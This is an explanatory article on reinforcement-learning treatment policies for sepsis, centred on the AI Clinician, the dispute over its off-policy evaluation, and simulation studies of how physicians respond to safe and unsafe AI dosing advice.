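# Designing AI treatment advice that novice and overloaded physicians can use safely

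## What is a learned treatment policy, and why does its interface affect patient safety?

A learned treatment policy is a rule, learned from data, that recommends a treatment based on a patient's recorded condition. It is a form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, warnings or recommendations. Researchers build these policies with reinforcement learning, a method that learns which action to take in each situation to maximise the total reward over time. *medR* (2026) covers sepsis treatment, mechanical ventilation and the dosing of continuous kidney replacement therapy, and *TECM* (2025) applies the method to heparin, an anti-clotting drug, in surgical patients with sepsis.

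Most of this work relies on old patient records. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes a field with many policies but little evidence about what happens when a hospital uses one. Acute-care studies commonly train policies on one or two intensive-care databases and compare their estimated results. At the bedside, a physician would read the policy's recommendation and then decide which treatment the patient receives.

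### From hospital records to a recommended dose

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall so low that the organs get too little blood. Physicians give antibiotics for the infection, intravenous fluid to fill the circulation, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Excess fluid collects in the lungs, and a high vasopressor dose can cut off blood to the gut or fingers. *TECM* notes that international guidelines call for adjusting doses and timing to the patient's measurements as the disease develops. Physicians therefore make the same decision hour after hour, and each dose changes the patient's condition before the next. Sepsis has become the field's recurring test case because of these repeated decisions, its grave outcomes, and the large sets of records available. The AI Clinician, published in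 2018, is one policy that came from this work.

To treat dosing as a reinforcement learning problem, researchers have to define a state, an action and a reward. The state, s, is the information the software has about the patient at the moment of decision, such as vital signs, laboratory values and age. In *medR*, the state consists of 46 features, and the data cover 7,501 adults from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. The action, a, is a dose. *medR* divides fluid volume and vasopressor dose into five ranges each, which makes 25 possible actions, so such a policy recommends a pair of ranges rather than an exact prescription. The reward is the score the method tries to maximise. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses the simplest kind, +1 if the patient survived and −1 if not, counted once at the end.

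Designers must also choose the time step, which determines how often a physician might see new advice. The graph-based study pools measurements over four hours, while *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) compares policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours.

A policy, π, gives each action a probability in each state. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set out the standard mathematics, whose central quantity is the action value or Q-value: the estimated total future reward of taking one action now and following a stated policy afterwards. In symbols,

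Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here R is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the patient will be in state s′ at the next step, V(s′) is the total reward expected from that state under the stated policy, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. The best-known learning procedure, Q-learning, starts with a guess at the value of every pair of state and action. At each step in the records, it moves the guess for the recorded action slightly towards the reward that followed plus the highest current guess for the next state. If the only reward comes at death or discharge, the guesses for the final hours change first, and those for earlier hours change as the procedure repeats. With fixed records, the procedure may favour a dose that hardly anyone gave. *medR* therefore uses Batch-Constrained Q-Learning, a variant that keeps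 the policy near the actions in the data.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is still low at three in the morning after two litres of fluid. In this invented example, the policy assigns an action value of 0.50 to another half litre and 0.60 to a low vasopressor dose. If the final reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, and γ = 1, an action value Q corresponds to a survival probability of (1 + Q)/2. The survival probabilities are therefore 75% with more fluid and 80% with the vasopressor, so the software recommends the vasopressor. Both percentages assume that the policy will also choose the dose every hour after that until the end of treatment. If the doctor on duty makes different choices later in the night, the percentages apply to a different course of treatment from the one the patient receives.

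### Why a recommendation is not a risk score

Many hospitals are already familiar with software that predicts outcomes. A risk model might put a patient's chance of dying in hospital at 30% without recommending a treatment. Such a model learns from labels that record whether each past patient died. Reinforcement learning, as Yu and colleagues explain, has no correct answers to copy. The records show the dose each patient received and what happened next, but not the right dose or the outcome that any of the other 24 doses would have produced.

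The missing outcomes make a policy harder to learn and harder to check. The sickest patients receive different treatment, for reasons the record only partly captures, so a method can attribute deaths to a drug when the illness caused them. Zhao regards this as the core problem of the approach. A policy is also harder to move to another hospital than a risk model, because it has to stay accurate for new patients even in the conditions they reach after it has changed their treatment. Physicians get poor feedback on a policy too. They can detect a risk score that is too high by comparing it with the death rate over many patients, but they cannot tell from a single patient's outcome that a dose was wrong, because no one sees how that patient would have fared otherwise. Most experiments on software advice for physicians concern diagnosis or prediction, where a correct answer exists, so their findings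 apply to treatment policies only with some caution.

### The physician as part of the system

Clinicians may accept a recommendation, modify it, delay it or ignore it. Zhao calls the result "a joint human–AI policy", and a short formula makes the idea exact. Let the policy recommend r in state s with probability π(r | s). Let the physician, who sees r, then order a with probability h(a | s, r). The patient receives a with probability

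P(a | s) = Σ_r π(r | s) h(a | s, r)

The sum covers every recommendation the software might make. The developers control π. The physician's habits, training, workload and trust all affect h. The screen also affects h, because physicians respond to a recommendation's wording, its position, the information next to it, and the number of clicks needed to accept or refuse it.

An invented example shows how the interface can determine whether the same policy increases or reduces harm. A patient needs a vasopressor, and a further litre of fluid would be harmful. Without software, physicians on this unit would order the litre in 15% of such cases. The policy recommends the vasopressor with probability 0.8 and the litre with probability 0.2. The hospital installs a screen that opens with the recommended order already filled in. Physicians then order the litre 90% of the time when the policy recommends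 it and 5% of the time when it recommends the vasopressor. The patient gets the harmful litre with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, which is worse than with no software. Another screen shows the fluid balance beside the recommendation and leaves the order blank. With this screen, physicians accept a recommendation for the litre only 30% of the time, and the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, which is better than with no software.

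The second screen may make physicians doubt good advice as well as bad. If they order the litre in 15% of the cases where the software correctly proposes the vasopressor, the total rises to 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18, and the hospital would again have done better without the software. An interface therefore has to be judged both on how often physicians follow bad advice and on how often they reject good advice.

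Many policies always recommend the action with the highest value. The sum then has a single term, so in a given state the patient's treatment depends only on how the physician responds to that one recommendation.

The formula simplifies in several ways. Physicians notice things that the record lacks, such as swollen legs or a patient's grey colour, so h(a | s, r) is an average over whatever they notice at the bedside. This extra knowledge is the best reason to have a physician make the final decision, and it is lost when a screen discourages them from looking at the patient. The value of h also changes as physicians learn what to expect from a system and adjust. And the treatment a nurse gives may differ from the doctor's order, a difference that Zhao wants studies to report.

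Even so, the usual evidence for a policy covers only part of the formula. Researchers mostly score a policy by off-policy evaluation, which uses old records to estimate how it would have performed, without using it on patients. The estimate covers π but not h, and as Zhao points out, it does not measure usability or whether clinicians will follow the advice.

### How reliance goes wrong

*Over-reliance* means following advice that is wrong. For example, the software proposes another litre of fluid for a patient whose lungs already hold too much water, and the doctor orders it. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. The software proposes a vasopressor, but the doctor prefers to wait, and the patient's blood pressure stays too low for two more hours. *Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as when a doctor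 starts the vasopressor at three and turns down the litre at five after hearing crackles in the lungs. A high acceptance rate doesn't show that a unit is using the software safely, because as long as the software makes no mistakes, a unit that accepts everything has the same rate as one with excellent judgement.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, a doctor might order the recommended dose without opening the fluid chart. If the dose happens to be right, the habit does no harm on that occasion. Over-reliance can also occur without automation bias, because a careful doctor can check the chart, examine the patient, and still follow wrong advice.

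Too many warnings cause a different problem, *alert fatigue*, in which clinicians respond less to alerts because there are many of them and few are useful. A doctor who has closed forty trivial pop-ups since midnight may also close the next one, which warns of a tenfold overdose. An *override* is a clinician's decision to dismiss an alert or act against a recommendation, and many overrides are correct. Zhao warns that both automation bias and alert fatigue can cause harm even when the model is highly accurate when tested by itself.

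A *use error* is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result the device's maker did not intend. Suppose the screen shows a vasopressor dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The doctor types 0.1 into a pump that expects micrograms per minute, so an 80-kilogram patient gets one eightieth of the dose. The patient goes almost untreated even though the advice was right and the doctor agreed with it.

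### Usability as a safety property

ISO 9241-11, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. This covers more than ease of use. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach their goals. Efficiency relates the results to the time, effort and other resources spent, and satisfaction is how far users' responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations. The context includes the users, their tasks and resources, and the physical and organisational surroundings. Usability is therefore an outcome of use, "not an attribute of a product". If a dosing screen works well for rested specialists at noon, that does not show it is usable for novice or overloaded physicians.

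IEC 62366-1, *Medical devices* (2015), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard, instead defines usability as the characteristic of a user interface that facilitates use and thereby establishes effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. A note to the definition says that each of these aspects can either increase or decrease safety. The pre-filled order in the example above is efficient, and many physicians would like it, so a satisfaction survey would have missed that it more than doubled the harmful doses compared with the slower screen.

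A physician's slip can be a hazard of the device because the device's design can contribute to it. Both standards trace use errors to a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the environment, and ISO prefers the term "use error" to "user error" to avoid assigning blame in advance. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), non-binding guidance from the US regulator, includes such hazards in the same risk analysis as sharp edges and electric current. According to FDA, they can arise when an interface's design leads people to misread, misunderstand or fail to act on information. Treating the slip as a device hazard also has a practical benefit. If a hospital reprimands one doctor for the pump mistake, the next doctor still sees the same units on the screen, but if the manufacturer shows the dose in the pump's own units, the mistake becomes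 less likely for everyone.

Physicians still have a duty to think. IEC acknowledges that manufacturers can control only some forms of incorrect use, and it separates out "abnormal use", such as sabotage or reckless disregard of safety information, which no reasonable interface could prevent. But a tired doctor who accepts a plausible dose too quickly is making a use error, which occurs in normal use, and the manufacturer can foresee it.

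Over-reliance is harder to classify under these definitions than the pump mistake. When a policy recommends a harmful dose and a doctor orders it, the error can be seen as a failure of the software or of its user. IEC excludes unexpected results that a device malfunction causes. FDA excludes only results caused solely by device failure, and it recognises hazards that involve both device failure and use. FDA's reading suits learned policies better because their makers rely on physicians to catch bad advice, so an interface that makes physicians unlikely to catch it is defective even if the policy is usually right.

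The device standard has also moved closer to such cases. According to the catalogue of EVS, the Estonian standards body, the 2007 edition did not apply to clinical decision-making relating to the use of a device. That exclusion is absent from the 2015 scope clause and from the one in AAMI's *Medical devices* (2020), the American edition with the latest amendment, which lists "loss or degradation of clinical performance" among the hazards of use error. The omission alone does not settle how far the standard applies to clinical judgement, or what tests a regulator will require for a given product.

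### Two physicians

ISO speaks of user groups, subsets of users whose characteristics, tasks or surroundings could influence usability. Two physicians stand for the groups that matter most for treatment advice. One is a junior doctor, a year or two out of medical school, who covers an intensive care unit at night. This doctor can read a blood pressure and knows the usual doses, but has no way to judge how a policy arrived at its recommendation or whether it has seen enough patients like this one. The senior colleague has treated sepsis for twenty years and could often tell within a few minutes that a dose was wrong. With eleven other patients, a ringing telephone and a family waiting outside, those few minutes are not there. (Studies draw the line between junior and senior in different places, so the labels need a definition each time.)

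FDA's list of situations that lead to use-related hazards covers both doctors. A device can require cognitive abilities that its user lacks, as with the junior doctor, or the surroundings can impair abilities that the user has, as with the senior doctor. In the formula, the two doctors have different functions h, although the software sends both the same r. A page of supporting detail might let the senior doctor spot the error on a quiet day but go unread on a busy one, and it might persuade the junior doctor simply because it looks thorough.

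## What does a clinician who has not studied reinforcement learning need to know?

A junior doctor on a night shift cannot check the calculations behind a recommended dose and does not need to. The doctor needs only a few facts about what the dose represents and when to double-check it. The AI Clinician is a good system for learning these facts because its developers described its design in detail, critics challenged it publicly, and researchers still use it in experiments.

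### How the AI Clinician arrives at a dose

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, developed the system on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston teaching hospital. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units across the United States. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis, and summarised each step with 48 variables. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar summaries into 750 patient states. Two patients in the same state get the same recommendation, even if a physician would see important differences between them.

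The dose grid, like the one in *medR*, combines five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 options. The lowest level of each means none is given, and the other four divide the doses clinicians had given into quarters. The software displays the middle value of each range, so the dose looks more exact than it is. The top fluid level covers everything above 530 millilitres in four hours, so 600 millilitres and two litres count as the same action.

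The reward was +100 for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who had died, with no intermediate rewards. For each state and dose, the team counted how often patients moved to every other state and turned the counts into probabilities. They then used *policy iteration*, which starts with an arbitrary policy, calculates the expected total reward from every state, and switches each state to the dose with the highest expected total reward. It repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

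To keep the policy close to real practice, the team restricted it to actions that clinicians took fairly often and dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had taken the recommended action. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, 5% or fewer had taken it.

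On the records from the 128 test units, the policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the treatment patients received. It generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor. Under it, patients would have been on a vasopressor 30% of the time instead of 17%.

### The dispute over its results

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that the same evaluation also made withholding treatment look good. For comparison, the 2018 team had scored a "zero-drug" policy, which never gives fluid or vasopressors. This policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the team's 500 versions of the model.

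The reason lies in the team's method of off-policy evaluation, *weighted importance sampling*. It gives each past patient a weight and averages the outcomes:

V = Σ_i w_i G_i / Σ_i w_i, where w_i = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / b(a_t | s_t)

Here G_i is the total reward for patient i, π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the new policy gives the dose recorded at step t, and b(a_t | s_t) is the probability that clinicians gave it. The team set the policy to give its recommended dose with probability 0.99 and spread the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other 24 doses. Suppose clinicians chose the recorded dose in a quarter of similar cases. If the policy recommends that dose, the step multiplies the patient's weight by 0.99/0.25, or about 4. If it recommends a different dose, the step multiplies the weight by (0.01/24)/0.25, or about 0.002, so the patient then counts for almost nothing in the average.

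Only patients who never received either drug count toward the zero-drug policy's score. They were the least ill and mostly survived, so the score is high. Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician benefits from a similar bias. When doctors treat a very sick patient correctly and the patient still dies, the death lowers the clinicians' score but hardly affects the score of a policy that would have chosen different doses.

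They also objected to the four-hour step. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The summary may then show a normal pressure and a vasopressor, so a policy could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. They then built their own version with a one-hour step, using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. One patient's mean arterial pressure was below the usual target of 65 mmHg for hours, and their version recommended no treatment.

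In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues said the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They gave the same explanation for the zero-drug score but denied that it applied to their policy, because a policy biased towards healthy, untreated patients would mostly recommend no drugs. They also pointed out that the critics had used different patients and a different model, and that the doctors in the critics' example had themselves tolerated a very low pressure for more than ten hours. They conceded that four hours is "quite coarse".

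The reply is convincing about the critics' re-creation but less convincing about the evaluation. Even if a policy recommends plenty of vasopressor, its score can still depend on an unrepresentative minority of patients whose doctors happened to choose the policy's doses for many hours in a row. The zero-drug result showed that the evaluation method can favour a policy that leaves patients in shock untreated, and the reply does not rule out a milder form of this problem in the AI Clinician's score.

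The 2018 paper also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. This is weak evidence too, because patients who respond well to ordinary treatment may be easier to match. The comparison also averaged the differences between each patient's actual and recommended doses over time. As Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge, a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

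### What a recommended dose means at the bedside

The AI Clinician recommends doses to improve survival at 90 days, but a junior doctor will probably read its advice as being about the next hour. *Artificial intelligence in health care* outlines the traditional approach, in which the doctor sets a blood pressure target, gives fluid until it brings no further improvement, and then adds a vasopressor if the patient is still in shock. A policy rewarded only for survival has no pressure target. Jeter and colleagues objected that such a policy never learns how doses and blood pressure are related. Komorowski and colleagues defend the choice with trials in which different pressure targets made no difference to mortality, and others in which better short-term measurements went with worse survival. The recommended dose may not improve the patient's blood pressure that night, so the doctor on duty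 still needs to monitor it.

If the reward, which defines success for the software, depends only on survival, a patient who survives on dialysis earns the same reward as one who recovers fully. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a reward also ignores secondary goals such as a shorter stay or a lower cost. Adding goals is risky too. The paper describes an earlier sepsis project whose reward also penalised high organ-failure scores. The sickest patients incurred these penalties even though doctors treated them aggressively, and the records held no similar untreated patients for comparison. The resulting policy recommended less aggressive treatment for severe sepsis. A doctor therefore has to ask what the software counts as success and consider what it leaves out, including side effects, other illnesses and what the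 patient wants.

Estimates are least reliable for treatments that few patients received. Suppose ten rarely used doses each give a 60% chance of survival, and the records hold five patients for each dose. The chance that all five survive on a particular dose is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is 1 − (1 − 0.078)¹⁰, or about 55%. A method that picks the highest value will then choose that dose and estimate its survival rate at 100%. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) restates this concern for severely ill patients, whose usual treatments have consistently low rewards while rarer ones may have high but noisy estimates. Before acting on a surprising dose, a doctor should want to know how many similar patients received it, because an estimate based on six patients is little better than anecdote.

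Some of the unrecorded reasons for past treatment were sound. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of patients with bleeding around the brain whose arteries go into spasm, for whom doctors may deliberately use vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal. Other patients were near the end of life, and their doctors left low blood pressure untreated. The 2018 team tried to exclude patients whose treatment had stopped, but some will have remained. In those patients' records, untreated low pressure comes shortly before death, so vasopressors look more beneficial than they are. The doctor at the bedside often knows the missing reason, which is a good ground for overriding the AI's advice.

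The database also lists laboratory results by when the sample was taken, so the AI Clinician's training used some results that doctors had not yet received. In live use, the software would have to wait for those results too.

A good off-policy evaluation result is a reason to run a randomised trial, but it cannot replace one. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients or wards get the advice, so unrecorded differences between the groups tend to even out. Off-policy evaluation relies on old records, and clinicians' unrecorded reasons for choosing treatments can bias its results.

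Averages can also hide the cases in which a policy does badly. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a later sepsis model, which uses the most similar past patients to estimate hospital mortality under twelve treatment plans and recommends the plan with the lowest estimate. In 6,928 patients, the model's estimated value was 2.97 points higher than that of the original clinicians (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). In patients with abnormal values in several organ systems, it was 2.98 points lower (−6.24 to 1.38). That interval includes zero, but the drop relative to other patients was statistically significant. Severe illness alone did not produce such a drop, so the difficulty seems to come from the complexity of the cases.

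A panel of five sepsis experts then rated the treatment options in six complex cases. By their ratings, physicians without advice chose the best treatment in 47.1% of decisions, while always following the model's single recommendation would have given it in 31.8%. So a system can look better than doctors on average but do worse in the cases where they most want help.

### An action value depends on the doses that follow

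Suppose a policy gives dose A an action value of 0.71, dose B 0.70 and dose C 0.42, each with a standard error of 0.05, and the software displays only "A". On the scale used in the earlier vasopressor example, these values correspond to survival probabilities of 85.5%, 85% and 71%.

If the errors are independent, the difference between A and B has a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07, which is seven times the difference. If the errors are also normally distributed, there is about a 56% chance that A is the better dose. C trails both by at least 0.28, or about four standard errors, so the evidence against it is much stronger. A senior doctor might prefer B because it suits the patient's weak heart, and on these numbers that choice has no measurable disadvantage. A screen that shows only A makes choosing B look like overriding the best treatment.

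As in the earlier vasopressor example, all three values assume that the policy chooses every later dose. Write V^π and Q^π for the values of states and actions on this assumption, and V^u and Q^u for their values if usual care takes over after the first dose. The formula for the action value then becomes

Q^u(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V^u(s′)

The same dose given to the same patient, with the same immediate effects, can have a different value under the policy than under usual care, because its value also depends on the care that follows. Suppose there is no immediate reward (R = 0) and later outcomes are not discounted (γ = 1). After dose A, the patient is equally likely to stabilise, which has a value of 0.90, or to become unstable and need quick adjustments. If the policy makes those adjustments on time, the unstable condition has a value of 0.52, and the value of A is 0.5 ×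 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.71. Under usual care the adjustments come late, so the value of the unstable condition falls to 0.42, and the value of A is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.66.

Dose B's value depends less on later care. Its unstable branch is worth 0.50 under the policy and 0.48 under usual care, so B falls only from 0.70 to 0.69, which puts it ahead of A at 0.66. The gap of 0.03 is still smaller than its standard error, so the doctor should not conclude that B is better. But the ranking of the doses depends on an assumption about later care that the screen doesn't show. An overloaded doctor who accepts A at three in the morning and cannot return until nine may have chosen the dose with the lower estimated value.

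### Set-valued policies

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) proposes software that uses a rule called a set-valued policy to offer every near-equivalent action instead of a single best one. A doctor can then choose among these actions based on factors that the reward omits, such as side effects or the patient's preferences.

The obvious way to build the set, keeping every dose whose action value is within, say, 5% of the best, can let losses compound over 72 hours. In the example, the cut-off is 0.95 × 0.71, or about 0.67, so the set includes A and B but not C. These action values are calculated as if the doctor will give the best dose at every later step, but a doctor with several options may choose the least good one each time. Seventy-two hours contain 18 four-hour steps, and 18 successive losses of 5% could leave only 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, of the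 original value.

Tang and colleagues therefore value a set by its worst member:

V^π(s) = min_{a ∈ π(s)} Q^π(s, a)

A dose a stays in the set for a patient in state s only if Q^π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ)V*(s). Here V*(s) is the best value achievable from that state, ζ is the fraction of it that may be lost, and Q^π(s, a) is the value of giving the dose if the doctor then makes the worst permitted choice at every later step. The total loss therefore stays within ζ whichever permitted doses the doctor picks. The limit is a percentage because a fixed loss that a stable patient could tolerate might be devastating for a very sick one. The algorithm resembles Q-learning, but it updates each value from the worst acceptable action in the next state rather than the best. The mathematical guarantee requires that patients never return to an earlier state and that rewards are never negative. The sepsis data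 do not meet these conditions, so the method has only experimental support there.

The sepsis experiment used 20,940 patients and the AI Clinician's scheme of 750 states and 25 actions, with fluid ranges that a critical care physician helped revise. With a 5% margin, half of the states had more than one acceptable dose. Sicker patients had fewer options on average, perhaps because the choice of treatment matters more when a patient is unstable.

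Some sets of near-equivalent treatments oddly included very high doses of both drugs alongside no treatment at all. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that their outcomes were similar either way. The records may instead have held too little information to tell the two options apart. A doctor would need to know which explanation was right before choosing freely between them.

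A set-valued policy does not solve the problem of uncertain estimates either. In the example, a rarely used dose with a value of 0.60 and a standard error of 0.20 would fall outside the set, although it might be the best dose.

More options do not guarantee better decisions, either. When Sivaraman and colleagues showed physicians the two or three plans with the lowest predicted mortality, the physicians chose the best treatment in 47.9% of decisions, about as often as without advice. But those plans did not have to be nearly equivalent, so the experiment did not directly test Tang and colleagues' method.

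### The 2022 hazard analysis

Doctors also need to know whether a policy will avoid plainly dangerous doses. Festor and colleagues, including members of the original team, examined the AI Clinician with a procedure from safety engineering. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards, each involving too much or too little of one or both drugs. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which roughly indicates how full the circulation is.

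| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low blood pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 54% of 29,089 cases |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | More than 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 2.5% of 118,869 cases |
| Untreated lack of fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 55 mmHg or less, central venous pressure of 5 mmHg or less | No fluid | 54% of 661 cases |
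| Too much fluid | Mean arterial pressure of at least 75 mmHg, central venous pressure of at least 15 mmHg, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 37% of 9,409 cases |

For three of the hazards, the original policy recommended fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians had made. For untreated lack of fluid, the difference was not statistically significant. The team then changed the reward to subtract 30 points for each hazardous decision in the training records and retrained the policy with Q-learning. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error.

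Clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions at 984,269 decision points (2.2%). The original policy would have made 20,079, and the retrained one 18,929 (1.9%), which is 12% fewer than the clinicians. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, but a fall was to be expected because the new reward included penalties that the old one lacked.

The gain is modest. A penalty makes the policy less likely to recommend a hazardous dose but doesn't forbid it, and the retrained policy still recommends one of the four hazards about once every 52 decision points. A fixed rule could block all of these doses, but it would also block them for the few patients who need them. A doctor should not assume that a "safe" version of a policy contains such a rule.

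The comparison with clinicians also needs care, because doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients with less organ failure and may have judged that these patients could tolerate it. The study did not measure what happened to patients after safe or unsafe decisions, so 12% fewer hazardous decisions does not mean 12% less harm. Festor and colleagues also name hazards they left out, such as rapid fluid infusions for patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. A novice can still use the four definitions to check a recommendation against the blood pressure, venous pressure and fluid balance on the chart, without knowing any reinforcement learning.

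Festor and colleagues still described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, unsuitable for real use as it stands. Since then, researchers have used it mainly to study physicians, including in simulations that test whether intensive-care physicians notice unsafe advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) builds on it to study how clinicians respond to treatment recommendations. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* uses its doses in 24 patient scenarios to test how advice and explanations affect prescribing. In October 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues still considered it unclear whether sepsis treatment systems of this kind would improve decisions in practice.

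## Do physicians notice unsafe treatment recommendations?

The most direct evidence comes from a simulated intensive care ward in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 intensive-care physicians dosing advice for patients with sepsis, some of it dangerous, and asked whether they would stop it from taking effect. The researchers made up all the advice, in the form a reinforcement learning system would use, so the experiment measures how physicians respond to such advice and does not depend on how good any real system's advice is.

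### The Imperial College simulation

Each physician entered a room with a patient mannequin, a working vital-signs monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a large screen. A member of the research team played the bedside nurse and gave only standard answers. After examining the patient, the physician chose a fluid rate and a dose of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, for the next hour. Physicians also said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves. The screen then showed the AI's doses with four kinds of explanation, and the physician could revise the prescription.

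The last question, about safety, was whether the physician would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically. The team asked this separately because a physician can disagree with a dose without thinking it threatens the patient.

Each physician saw six patients, four with safe advice and two with unsafe advice, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe recommendations. The first recommendation was always safe, so that physicians began with some trust in the system. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, in line with the 2022 hazard analysis. In one case, the AI recommended a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

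Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). They could clearly tell the two apart, but they did not stop about one unsafe recommendation in six. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations, which also counts physicians who did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. The abstract compares this with the 29% for safe recommendations, which excludes such requests, so the two figures measure different things. Counting these requests also assumes that the senior colleague would have caught the error. That is likely if one is available, but no senior colleague gave an opinion in the experiment.

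The team classed physicians with less than five years of intensive-care experience as junior and the others as senior. Juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 83%. The difference of four points has a standard error of about nine, so it is no evidence that seniors were better at this task. (Experience made more difference in a mammography experiment that *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes, though wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers.)

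These two figures should average to the overall 83%, but they fall slightly short, possibly because of a single trial. Another percentage in the paper implies that 21 of the 38 physicians were senior. If so, juniors stopped 27 of 34 unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 35 of 42. That totals 62 of 76, or 82%, while an overall rate of 83% requires 63.

Juniors and seniors differed much more in how often they asked for another opinion, which juniors did in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. With these requests included, juniors stopped or referred 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. How safely a junior doctor can use such a system may therefore depend heavily on whether someone is available to give a second opinion. Unsafe advice also made physicians more likely to want another opinion. They wanted one in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, in 57% after unsafe advice and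 in 36% after safe advice.

In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, had correctly stopped the recommendation but then accepted it. That is about 5% of the 38, but with so few people the true rate could be from under 1% to about 18%.

Whether a physician stops a recommendation is also an incomplete measure of its influence. Physicians changed their prescription in 105 of the 228 trials (46%) after seeing the advice. Festor and colleagues measured how far they moved with the formula

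influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

A value of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Suppose a physician first chooses 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, the AI recommends 0.60, and the physician settles on 0.20. The influence is 0.10/0.50, or 0.2. This physician might well stop the AI's dose as unsafe and still, because of it, give twice as much noradrenaline as they first chose.

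In the experiment, this measure did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, mainly because the unsafe doses were much further from the physicians' initial doses. The physicians who shifted most tended to be those who asked for another opinion, so a colleague might have corrected some of these shifts. Advice also shifted doses in the group's earlier experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors and written cases, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*.

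### Where the physicians looked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable recordings for 19 of the 38. Only six of those 19 (32%) were senior, compared with 55% of the whole group, so the recordings mostly show how juniors behaved. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports the analysis. Although this paper appeared first, it describes the same experiment, so it does not independently confirm the stop rates.

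The main measure was the number of fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen in unsafe cases and 704 in safe ones. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommended doses. Physicians fixated on the explanations 94 times on average in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones. That difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one. For each patient, the explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so a physician who read them closely would have found no clue that the dose was wrong.

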